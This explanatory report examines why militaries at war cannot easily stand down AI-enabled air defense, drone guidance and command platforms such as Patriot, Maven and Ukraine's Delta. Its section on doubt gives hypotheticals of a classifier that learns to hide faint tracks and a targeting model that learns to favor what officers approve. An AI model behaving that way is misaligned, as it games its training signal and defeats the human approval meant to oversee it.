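# Why a state at war cannot easily stand down AI-enabled defense and command systems

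## What these systems do and what it would mean to stand one down

Armed forces use software to do part of the work of war. In air defense, it picks out aircraft, missiles and drones from radar echoes and helps crews decide what to shoot at. In command posts, it merges reports from many sensors and suggests what to strike. Much of this is old. The first such systems followed rules that engineers wrote by hand, and a system that works this way is an automated system. In an AI-enabled system, software that learned its behavior from data, or a language model like those behind chatbots, does part of the detecting, sorting, recommending or steering.

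Either kind of system can fail, and an army that stops trusting one can switch it off. Doing so in peacetime costs money and causes some embarrassment, but during an attack the army may lose the city or base that the system protects. The risk depends largely on what the system does minute by minute and on who or what would do that work instead.

### From radar echo to interception

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, is a convenient example because the Army has published so much about it. Eighteen countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A battery has a radar, a control station on a truck, generators and several launchers. An engagement is one decision to fire at one target and what follows from it. It runs roughly as the Army describes in *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of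 a field manual.

The radar searches its sector and picks up an echo. The computer in the control station uses repeated echoes from the same object to create a track of its position, speed and heading, which it updates as the object moves. The computer or a crew member then classifies the track as friendly, hostile or unknown. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists the evidence behind that judgment: the object's location, its speed, the electronic signals it emits, and its response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. IFF is a coded radio exchange in which the battery transmits a challenge and a friendly aircraft with a working transponder and the right code replies.

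A missing reply to an identification signal proves little, since a friendly jet with a broken transponder is also silent. A 1991 US Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, told crews to send aircraft close to a contact that did not answer, and to assume it was an enemy if they had no time to do so.

Next the software ranks the threatening tracks and recommends which to engage. The computer sends a launch command by fiber-optic cable or radio when a crew member consents, or immediately if the crew has chosen automatic fire. The radar finds the missile in flight and opens a two-way data link, and the computer steers the missile toward the target until the missile's own seeker detects the target. In older versions, a fuse then sets off the warhead close to the target. The newer PAC-3 missile destroys its target by hitting it.

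Crews set identification and engagement separately, and the settings determine how much of this sequence a person touches.

| Setting | What the software does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the track and its data | Judges each track friendly, hostile or unknown |
| Automatic identification | Assigns the identity | Works from the software's label |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Flags and ranks threatening tracks | Orders each launch |
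| Automatic engagement | Fires on threats that meet preset criteria | Can halt the engagement |

Kahn and colleagues find nearly the same options, under other names, in Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard counterpart. Semi-automatic engagement is less safe than it sounds, because if automatic identification is on, the officer who orders the launch is accepting the software's label for the target and may have no time to look at the data behind it. Army guidance from 2002, which Kahn and colleagues cite, made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and warned that ballistic missiles leave very little time for a decision. Human consent has failed whether the software's label was right or wrong. In 2003, Patriot crews confirmed a wrong label and fired on allied aircraft. In 1988, the crew of an Aegis cruiser shot down an airliner that the software had identified correctly.

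US policy allows automatic fire in defense. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review many such weapons before the services develop or field them, but it exempts operator-supervised systems that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations, as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). In these attacks, a crew has too little warning, or faces too many incoming objects, to respond to each object individually.

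### From sensor feed to strike

A strike on a ground target usually allows more time and involves more people. US and NATO commands use the Palantir-built Maven Smart System to view data from many sources and manage targeting. Sensor fusion first combines drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents into one picture of what is where. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs the remaining steps, largely from the Pentagon's public demonstrations. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognize objects in images, draw a yellow box around a possible target. An analyst reviews the label. A user nominates the target, and an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user assigns one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

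In those demonstrations a person orders the strike, but how much that person checks first can vary. An officer can open the original video, ask when the sensor recorded it, look for a second source and find out who else uses the building. A human has still made the decision if the officer only glances at the yellow box and approves.

During the 2026 US war against Iran, US forces used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Task & Purpose) confirmed that the declaration is authentic. The average is about one target every three minutes, but this does not show how long anyone looked at a given target, because many teams may have worked in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the list long before.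 In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress, Stanley (2026) said that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds" and that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures must measure different parts of the process, but he did not explain which. If the whole process from detection to approval took seconds, nobody would have time to examine a target carefully.

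The official wording on human involvement is vague. The US directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares with the British "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies a minimum time or a particular check. The US wording is deliberately vague because, as US diplomats explained in 2016, the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

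A House bill of July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, according to Axios in *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Two months later, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough for real control when the software also shortens the time people have to intervene, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

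### Written rules, learned models and language models

Unlike Maven in 2026, Patriot in 2003 used identification rules that engineers had written. When such a system mislabels a jet, engineers can in principle find the rule responsible and rewrite it.

A computer-vision model learns its behavior from training images, so engineers cannot fix an error by finding and correcting a rule. The model may go wrong when the battlefield doesn't resemble those images, for example because of snow, a new kind of camouflage or a truck with its roof blown off. To fix it, engineers have to collect new examples, retrain the model and test it again, and the new version may do worse on cases the old one handled.

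Language models add another difficulty because nobody can list all their possible tasks in advance and test them, and a wrong answer reads as fluently as a right one. CSIS describes them interpreting an adversary's intent for analysts, proposing courses of action, and finding patterns across thousands of detections from the vision models. The range of tasks is also widening. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a tool built from AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own.

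This limits what the older record can prove. Patriot's history is good evidence about people and institutions, such as how far crews under pressure trust the system's labels and what an army does after its own missiles kill allied airmen. It is weak evidence about how long engineers need to diagnose a learned model, and it has almost no bearing on whether a model might pursue something its operators never intended.

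A single system can also combine several of these kinds. Maven contains ordinary database software, vision models and a language model, so an order to "turn off the AI" could mean removing one of these or all of them.

### Four responses to doubt

Suppose an air-defense battery guards a power station outside a city, and a learned classifier helps its crew tell attack drones from birds, decoys and friendly aircraft. One night the classifier labels a friendly helicopter as hostile. The crew catches the mistake, but the commander no longer trusts the classifier.

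The commander can keep using the system as it is. This takes no time and leaves the power station's protection unchanged, but the system may give another wrong label, and the crew may not catch it.

Restriction means keeping the system in service but forbidding some modes or uses. Here the commander orders manual identification, or forbids automatic fire along the route the helicopters fly. The change takes as long as passing an order. The battery loses speed and capacity, because a crew that judges tracks one at a time may handle three drones well but struggle with sixty. Militaries routinely restrict systems, even without a scandal. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can run a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

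Substitution replaces one component while the rest of the system keeps running. Engineers could reinstall last year's classifier or fit one from another supplier. If the replacement works, the battery loses little capability. But the replacement must already be available, and people must connect it, test it and teach the crew how it behaves. Going back to an earlier version might take hours, while installing a new one could easily take months. CSIS reports that in 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the language model inside Maven, and allowed them six months to do so.

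To stand the battery down is to stop using it altogether, with nothing equivalent in its place. The crew can do that in minutes. The loss is then everything the battery did, and Patriot shows how much can hang on one switch: a U.S. Army manual of 1987 credits its radar with the functions that nine radars perform in comparable systems, and without the radar and the computer the missiles have no guidance to the target. What remains is the manual fallback, meaning the people, skills, equipment and procedures that would do the work without the system. Against slow drones that might be spotters and machine guns. Against a ballistic missile there may be nothing. (If a second battery takes over first, the power station keeps its cover, and the case is not a stand-down in this sense.)

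So the quick ways to deal with the classifier reduce or remove the battery's cover, and removing the fault while keeping the cover is slow unless someone prepared for it beforehand. The owners of a command platform have more leeway. Without Maven, staffs could still plan strikes, more slowly and with more people, and the harm would build up over days, whereas the harm from losing air defense can come with the next raid.

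### Wrong by accident, or wrong by aim

The commander could have two kinds of doubt. One is about reliability, because the classifier may make too many combat errors. A combat error is a wrong detection, identification or engagement caused by noise, deception, bad data or haste, rather than by a wrong goal in the system. The Pentagon has long planned for such errors. Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, summarized at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists causes of "unintended engagements" that include human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding mistakes and enemy cyberattacks.

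The other kind concerns misalignment, which is when a system consistently pursues something other than what its operators intend. This does not require malice or anything like consciousness. For example, if engineers trained the classifier to give fewer false alarms because crews complained about them, it might learn to suppress faint tracks whenever the sky was crowded. It would then seem to work very well on quiet nights but fail in a mass attack. Similarly, a language model that ranks targets could learn to favor the ones officers tend to approve over the ones that matter most.

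A commander who doubts a system's reliability can compare its error rate with that of the people who would replace it. A classifier that is wrong one time in fifty may still be more accurate than a tired crew with binoculars, and the commander can then reasonably keep it on. That comparison is less useful if the system may be misaligned. A good record is less reassuring when the fault appears only in conditions that have not yet come up, and human approval is a weaker safeguard against a model that has learned what humans approve. Suspected misalignment is therefore the stronger reason, in principle, to stand a system down. During an operation, however, the commander sees the same error in either case, a friendly helicopter labeled as hostile.

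When does a state under attack stand such a system down, rather than carry on, restrict it or replace the part it distrusts? Counting the systems that stayed on is not enough to answer this, because a government that keeps a doubtful system running may have no workable way to stop or may have judged the system worth its errors, and the two cases can look identical from outside.

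## Where Ukraine and Russia rely on AI in combat

Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, and drones now carry out most strikes on both sides. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at over 95%. That figure includes many drones that contain no AI. What either army would lose by standing down its AI depends on the jobs the software does, which range from steering a drone in its last seconds of flight to detecting incoming drones by sound.

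Kateryna Bondar of CSIS has studied these jobs on both sides. Her early 2025 report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She found that AI did parts of a task, such as following a target or sorting footage, while people still decided what to attack. A National Guard programmer gave a similar account in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calling the current stage "task-level autonomy".

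### Steering a drone onto its target

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter carrying explosives. A pilot steers it into the target using video from its camera. Jamming disrupts the radio link between them with noise. Bondar describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 meters, so the link often fails just before impact. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about eleven seconds to cross 300 meters, and if it loses the link there, it can't correct its course without onboard guidance.

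With terminal guidance, a computer on the drone steers it through those last seconds. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot first flies toward the target area by hand while watching the signal-to-noise ratio on screen. If jamming becomes severe on the way, a cruise mode holds altitude, speed and heading until the drone has passed through it. Near the target, the pilot finds the vehicle in an enlarged corner of the picture and locks on. The tracker then looks for the same object in each video frame, and the software corrects the flight to keep the drone pointed at it. If the video link fails at this stage, the drone keeps going because the camera, tracker and flight controls are all on board. While the link lasts, the pilot can still adjust the aim.

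Not all of these trackers are AI in a strong sense. The simplest lock onto a patch of pixels. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, from the autumn of 2025, compares this to focus tracking in a camera. Such a tracker can lose a truck that drives into shadow. Newer modules are trained to recognize a truck and can keep tracking it past a tree line. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes such a module for $50 to $100. It uses one algorithm to follow the target, another to fly the drone, and a neural network to keep updating the target's outline.

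The benefit is probably large, but the published numbers are uncertain. Bondar's main figure is a rise in the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, gave the Kyiv Independent a similar figure. A third figure comes from a Ukrainian sergeant describing the HF-1, a drone from the German company Helsing, in DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026).

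| Who gave the figure | Hits without guidance | Hits with guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and manufacturers who spoke to CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Several interviewees agreed on it |
| Frontline operators who spoke to CSIS | 10–15%, or 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | None given | Operators' own estimates |
| Azhnyuk, to the Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | Preliminary results from one brigade using his products |
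| The sergeant, to DW | None given | Over 50% | Results near the city of Pokrovsk |

Every source in the table uses or sells the equipment, and none of the figures comes from a trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without it. A hit also doesn't necessarily destroy the target. Bondar's interviewees expected the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which can disable a tank without destroying it. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill, since a pilot who already hits 40% of the time would not quite double that rate, while a novice might improve sevenfold.

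The sergeant's figure is perhaps the most believable, because he also said that the HF-1 did badly at first. His unit's newer Helsing drone, the HX-2, can pick out targets for the pilot to confirm, but it cannot tell whether a target is already a wreck. When DW watched a mission, the motor failed to start on the first attempt. Clouds then disrupted the navigation, and the crew gave up. They later hit a truck in better weather. Helsing did not answer DW's question about the hit rate.

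Even under cautious assumptions, AI guidance is worth keeping on. If pilots hit 20% of the time without it and 50% with it, each hit takes two drones on average instead of five. A drone with The Fourth Law's guidance module costs $448, only slightly more than one without it, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones and they're already winning*. A commander who occasionally sees such a drone strike the wrong object has little reason to remove the module.

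Fiber-optic drones, however, can avoid jamming without AI. Each drone unspools a thin cable that carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, both armies had trouble getting machine learning to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fiber-optic drones instead. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 these made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth.

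Ukraine uses small fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones to hunt Russian supply convoys roughly 150 miles behind the front, too far for a control cable to reach. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the spread of AI targeting among these drones to 2026, a year after short-range quadcopters got it on a large scale.

Drones that fly deeper into Russia must cross a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the border. They navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite and terrain data, a method Bondar calls indispensable. The final approach can still be manual, as it mostly is for the Lyutyi, a drone reportedly behind up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. According to the Kyiv Independent, there was no chance that Ukraine would soon let deep-strike drones choose their own targets, because they spend so long over Russian cities.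 The software may fly the drone but not choose its target, which is a restriction in the sense used above.

### Hearing and stopping incoming drones

Russia's standard long-range attack drone is the Shahed, a propeller-driven Iranian design. Since late summer 2026 Russia has also launched thousands of faster jet-powered versions, the Geran-4 and Geran-5. Shaheds can fly low, where radar works less well, so Ukraine also listens for them.

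The acoustic network that Bondar describes is called Zvook. Each station has microphones, a curved mirror that concentrates sound, and a computer the size of a shoebox. The AI comes from Respeecher, a company that worked on synthetic voices for Hollywood before the war. Its models first separate possible threats from cars, birds and people, then sort the threats into types such as helicopters, cruise missiles and drones with gasoline engines. The newest stations also measure the direction of a sound, and the software can locate the aircraft where bearings from several stations cross and work out its course and speed.

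A Zvook station costs about $500 and can hear a drone up to 4.8 km away. The detection typically appears on the army's shared map within 12 seconds, during which a Shahed at 180 km/h flies about 600 meters. Bondar gives a false-positive rate of 1.6%, but that figure excludes drones the microphones miss, which matter more to a city than false alarms. Detection is also weaker for a new type of engine, because the team needs about a week to record enough of it to retrain the models. In early 2025 Zvook covered some 20,000 square kilometers, roughly 3% of Ukraine.

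A transmitting radar reveals its position to Russian forces, so crews now keep many radars off until the acoustic classifier sends an alert. If the army stopped trusting the classifier, it would have to turn the radars on without waiting for an alert, which would expose them again.

Ukrainian civilians also report air threats through a phone app called ePPO. They choose the type of threat and press a button. Software then estimates the threat's most likely path from the reports and sends it to air-defense officers within two to seven seconds. According to Bondar, the app had about 200,000 active users.

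Shooting the drones down involves less AI than finding them. Ukraine's interceptor drones chase Shaheds and ram them or explode nearby, and in 2025 most still depended on a pilot watching video. Azhnyuk, who was testing his own interceptors, told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian models lacked the AI found in Merops, an interceptor from a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Fedorov credited Ukrainian drones with shooting down more than 32,000 Russian reconnaissance and strike drones that year, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. If Azhnyuk was right, pilots flying by hand probably made most of those kills.

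Ukraine is automating more of its defense against jet-powered drones, which leave pilots less time to react. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports that more than a dozen gun turrets with computer vision stand around Kyiv. They fire during a drone's final approach and fill the air ahead of it with fragments. The turrets have shot down Geran-5s, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*. Ukraine also uses interceptor drones against the Geran-5, and Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026) shows one in the sights of a Sting S interceptor.

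Ukraine has quickly become better at stopping Russia's jet-powered drones. In September 2026 it stopped about 55% of 2,730, and some 1,200 got through. By early December it was stopping 80% of them and 95 to 100% of ordinary Shaheds, the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). Drapatyi did not credit AI with the improvement. He singled out Ukraine's F-16 pilots, who down 40% of the jet-powered drones, and said they were short of air-to-air missiles.

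### The shared map

Those acoustic alerts appear on Delta, the Ukrainian Defense Ministry's map. It takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text every day. Almost every unit commander can see enemy positions, equipment and movements on it with a phone or tablet. The ministry increasingly requires makers of reconnaissance drones, including foreign companies, to connect their products to Delta.

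Much of Delta's value comes from ordinary software. Showing a unit what its neighbor reported ten minutes ago takes a database and a network, but no learned model. AI mostly prepares information before it reaches Delta's map. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, processes thousands of chat messages a day, and pulls out names, places and equipment. Its founder told Bondar that it removes an estimated 99% of the human labor, but this is a seller's figure and doesn't measure accuracy. Drone operators can check for errors by flying drones to places Griselda has flagged.

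Ukraine also uses sensor-fusion software from Palantir, the company behind Maven. The software lets commanders act sooner when they might otherwise wait hours or days, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, thought AI was most useful in this kind of work. In 2025 he said it sifted "millions of gigabytes" that analysts could not otherwise manage (Euromaidan Press, 2025).

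### Recognizing targets in video

A Ukrainian Defense Ministry team called Avengers trains models to find Russian equipment in footage, but these models can quickly become less useful when the fighting changes. In 2022 the team trained on video from fixed cameras along main roads used by Russian columns. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, the columns disappeared and the models lost much of their use. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which the angles, resolution and size of objects keep changing.

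It now keeps a large collection of labeled images and a test set that shares no images with it. The test set includes tanks under nets, in bushes and in unusual colors, which helps show how often a model raises a false alarm. The team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model.

During live operations, the models rank the video feeds in VEZHA, Delta's streaming service, so that analysts look at a firefight before an empty field. In Bondar's account, people still did most of the classifying and logging. Because computing time is expensive, the ministry reserves automatic detection for the hardest recordings, such as blurred video from high altitude.

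Some drones run recognition software onboard. A Ukrainian kit called ZIR detects and locks onto targets from 1 km away. But Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the AI on these drones could distinguish a tank from a person and not much more. It could not tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. With such systems, the person who marks the target is the main protection against friendly fire.

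### The Russian counterparts

Russian forces rely on drones about as heavily. A colonel in Russia's drone forces said drones carry out up to 80% of all fire missions, according to Bondar's CSIS study *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. A Russian tool called Glaz/Groza performs some of Delta's functions. It turns drone footage into targeting data for artillery, and has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. The Defense Ministry's own battlefield network had performed poorly, with unreliable data links and little resistance to jamming. In 2025 the ministry announced Svod, a new system for sharing the tactical picture, and planned to test it with units that fall.

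Russia's military rates its AI for images and sound at 6 to 9 on a nine-step scale of technical maturity, where 9 means proven in use. It rates its AI for text at only 1 to 3. Russian commanders would therefore lose little if they switched off their AI for text.

The Lancet is a Russian drone that can circle before diving on a target. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar quotes an operator who said he can turn on an aid called "Ira" for the final approach, which then "takes over and does the job". But Bondar reports that Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of Lancets attacking Ukrainian naval drones thought a person had probably been steering. The technology has also failed. In a video from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armored vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute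 for the Study of War.

Bondar concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U drone. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but none of the radio parts that an operator would need to control the drone. Bondar also concludes that Russia went on using and developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. If the drone is autonomous, no soldier individually selected those victims. Russia's continued use of it is weak evidence that a state cannot stop, since Russia may have accepted the casualties.

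### How much of the fighting involves AI

There seems to be no official count of strikes in which AI steered the weapon, so estimates have to start from equipment. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* reports that by late 2025 dozens of types of guidance module were in circulation, some in thousands of drones. One maker, NORDA Dynamics, has reportedly delivered over 50,000 modules. That equals about 0.5% of the 10 million drones that KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) estimates Ukraine can build in a year. The share of drones with modules could be higher, because other makers also supply them and Ukraine may build fewer drones than it can.

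Other descriptions suggest a much larger share. The Kyiv Independent called AI "fairly standard issue" in FPV drones, and Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that virtually all of Ukraine's technological weapons had elements of it. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since a simple pixel tracker may or may not count as AI. The evidence supports only a range for late 2026. The share of attack drones with some automatic guidance is very likely well above the half percent of 2024. In the National Guard, the share that needs such guidance to get past jamming is probably below a third, because 70% of its drones are controlled by cable.

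The limit on AI's role is firmer for interceptions. F-16 pilots shoot down 40% of the jet-powered drones, so humans make at least that share of those kills, even without counting interceptor drones. A dozen or so turrets around one city cannot account for much of the rest.

Several people close to the war think AI matters less than its publicity suggests. Bondar suspects marketing drives much of the talk, because manufacturers need a way to stand out. A drone pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving targets badly. In the same article, Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs the company A19Lab, expected AI's direct effect on the battlefield to stay minimal for Ukraine. The number of drone strikes supports their view. Ukraine counted 819,737 successful strikes on video in 2025, far more than the known AI modules could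 account for unless the modules were much more common than the purchase figures suggest.

Axe thinks such judgments are out of date. He cites a Slovak volunteer who flew FPV drones until early 2025 and left disappointed by jamming, and argues that AI guidance has since largely solved the problem. He may well be right about middle-strike drones. At short range, the National Guard's move to cables is evidence against his view, because units would have had little reason to switch if onboard software had already made jamming harmless. Ukraine also gave units bonus points, exchangeable for equipment, for flying The Fourth Law's AI-guided drone, which suggests that some units needed encouragement to use it.

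### What switching each function off would cost

The grades below are judgments from this evidence, on the assumption that Ukraine switches off one function and leaves everything else running.

| Function | Lost within a day | Lost within a month | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance at short range | Many hits on targets with jammers nearby | Extra drones and practiced pilots for each hit, until units get more cable drones | Useful |
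| Guidance and navigation beyond cable range | Drones that must fly or strike without a link | Much of the campaign against convoys and refineries | Essential |
| Sound classification | Low-altitude warning in the areas it covers | Radars that Russia finds and destroys because they transmit more | Essential |
| Automatic aiming of turrets and interceptors | A last layer of defense at a few sites | Some protection for Kyiv against jet-powered drones | Marginal |
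| Delta as a whole | The common picture, including alerts to air-defense crews | Fast coordination of drones and artillery | Essential |
| AI that reads messages and intercepts for Delta | Some quick leads, while the map keeps working | Intelligence buried in a growing backlog | Useful |
| Target recognition in video | The ranking of live feeds | Hidden or distant equipment that tired analysts miss | Useful |

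Sound classification gets its grade partly because people could hardly do the work instead. Zvook needs nearly 280 stations to cover 20,000 square kilometers if each picks up sound within 4.8 km, and the army would need as many listeners on every shift to replace the software. The grade for long-range guidance is less certain because it relies on Axe for the convoys and on Bondar's industry sources for the deep strikes, about which Ukrainian officials say little.

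Losing Delta would hurt Ukraine most, but if a commander distrusted its AI, the army could disconnect Griselda or the video models and keep the map, with more work for analysts. The army does not have that option with a drone in a jammed area, because once the link is gone, only the software can steer it. On the Russian side, Glaz/Groza would probably rank as essential for the same reasons as Delta, and the Lancet's steering aid as marginal, since operators can fly the final approach themselves.

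## How US and NATO commands came to depend on the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System does for American headquarters much of what Delta does for Ukrainian units, and in principle its users could also disconnect the AI and keep the map. But Maven has taken over more kinds of work than Delta has, one company supplies the platform, and the Pentagon has been retiring the systems that staffs used before.

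### What the platform consists of

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that develops several kinds of AI, including models that recognize targets. Military commands use the results on a platform called the Maven Smart System, referred to below as "Maven". CSIS gives the fullest public account of the platform's parts.

The dependence starts with Maven's data feeds. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Many sensors produce data in their own formats. Before Maven, analysts had to consult disconnected terminals and sometimes carried printouts from one to another. Maven puts the sensor data on one map with the locations of friendly forces and civilians.

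Target-recognition models add labels to that map. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery for the US government, has produced many of these models, and Palantir has shown Maven displaying detections from another outside system. A command could therefore replace a recognition model it distrusted without replacing the platform. The strike workflow described earlier, from the yellow box to the choice of weapon, runs on the same map.

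Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects Maven to language models from other companies. Staff can use it to ask questions about documents they upload or to build assistants for particular jobs. Another tool helps them check which intelligence the US may share with allies. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If those estimates are right and the gains multiply, a command that lost only its language model would still do targeting ten times faster than one with neither technology.

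Maven's links to supply are newer. Stanley said the war against Iran had shown the need to plan operations around a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. His office is also bringing in data on readiness, supply chains and budgets. In one 17-day exercise, three contracting officers used Maven to plan support for deployed troops, according to the U.S. Army's *Contracting personnel use AI, Maven Smart System simulation during warfighter exercise*.

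### From drone video to a program of record

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Google, a major early supplier, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir stepped in soon afterward. The project survived Google's exit, but it was still small. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Stanley recalled a team of about 45 people.

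In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year, $480 million contract. The contract was to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. By March 2026 every combatant command used Maven (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026).

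On March 9, 2026, during the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, meaning one with its own line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. A policy analyst and former Marine officer called this "as permanent a position as a program can get" in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management platform. CSIS does not say how much of that is for Maven, whose share could be much smaller.

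Estimates of how many people use Maven differ. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 by applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months to a report of 20,000 users in May 2025. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that there were over 50,000, which would mean the number was doubling about every nine months. He wants to extend Maven to more than three million. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps had about 5,500 users in the month before an August 2026 training summit, and that its license has covered every Marine command, including the reserves, since October 1.

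NATO bought its own version in 2025. The software now runs across Allied Command Operations, which commands the alliance's military operations, and is NATO's first AI-enabled command system for war, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*. On November 27, 2026, Poland signed for five years of access at a cost of about $300 million (Weeks, 2026, *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*). Poland is bringing the software into every branch of its forces even as Europe seeks to rely less on American defense technology (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*).

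### Maven's share in the strikes on Iran

The strongest evidence that US commands rely on Maven comes from the 2026 campaign against Iran. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 over 38 days. Officials and analysts credit AI with these results, but their wording differs and they sometimes credit different products. These accounts include Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) and Stanley's court declaration, as reported in C4ISRNet's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

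| Source | Targets | Role given to AI |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Maven helped US forces strike them |
| Kane and Chaudhry | Roughly 1,000 in 24 hours | Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize them |
| Stanley's declaration, in C4ISRNet | 2,000 in four days | Grok helped US forces deploy munitions against them |
| Officials, in Terrill | More than 2,000 in 96 hours | US forces used Maven to identify and bomb them |
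| Stanley, to Congress | Upwards of 13,000 | Maven and a Pentagon data platform "enabled" the strikes |
| Stanley, in Breaking Defense | 13,000 in 38 days | The operation "leveraged" Maven |

None of these accounts gives the number of targets that Maven found first, or that planners would have missed without it. The government filed the declaration about Grok to support the dismissal of a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies Grok's data centers, which gave officials a reason to stress the model's military value. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what AI had done in the campaign.

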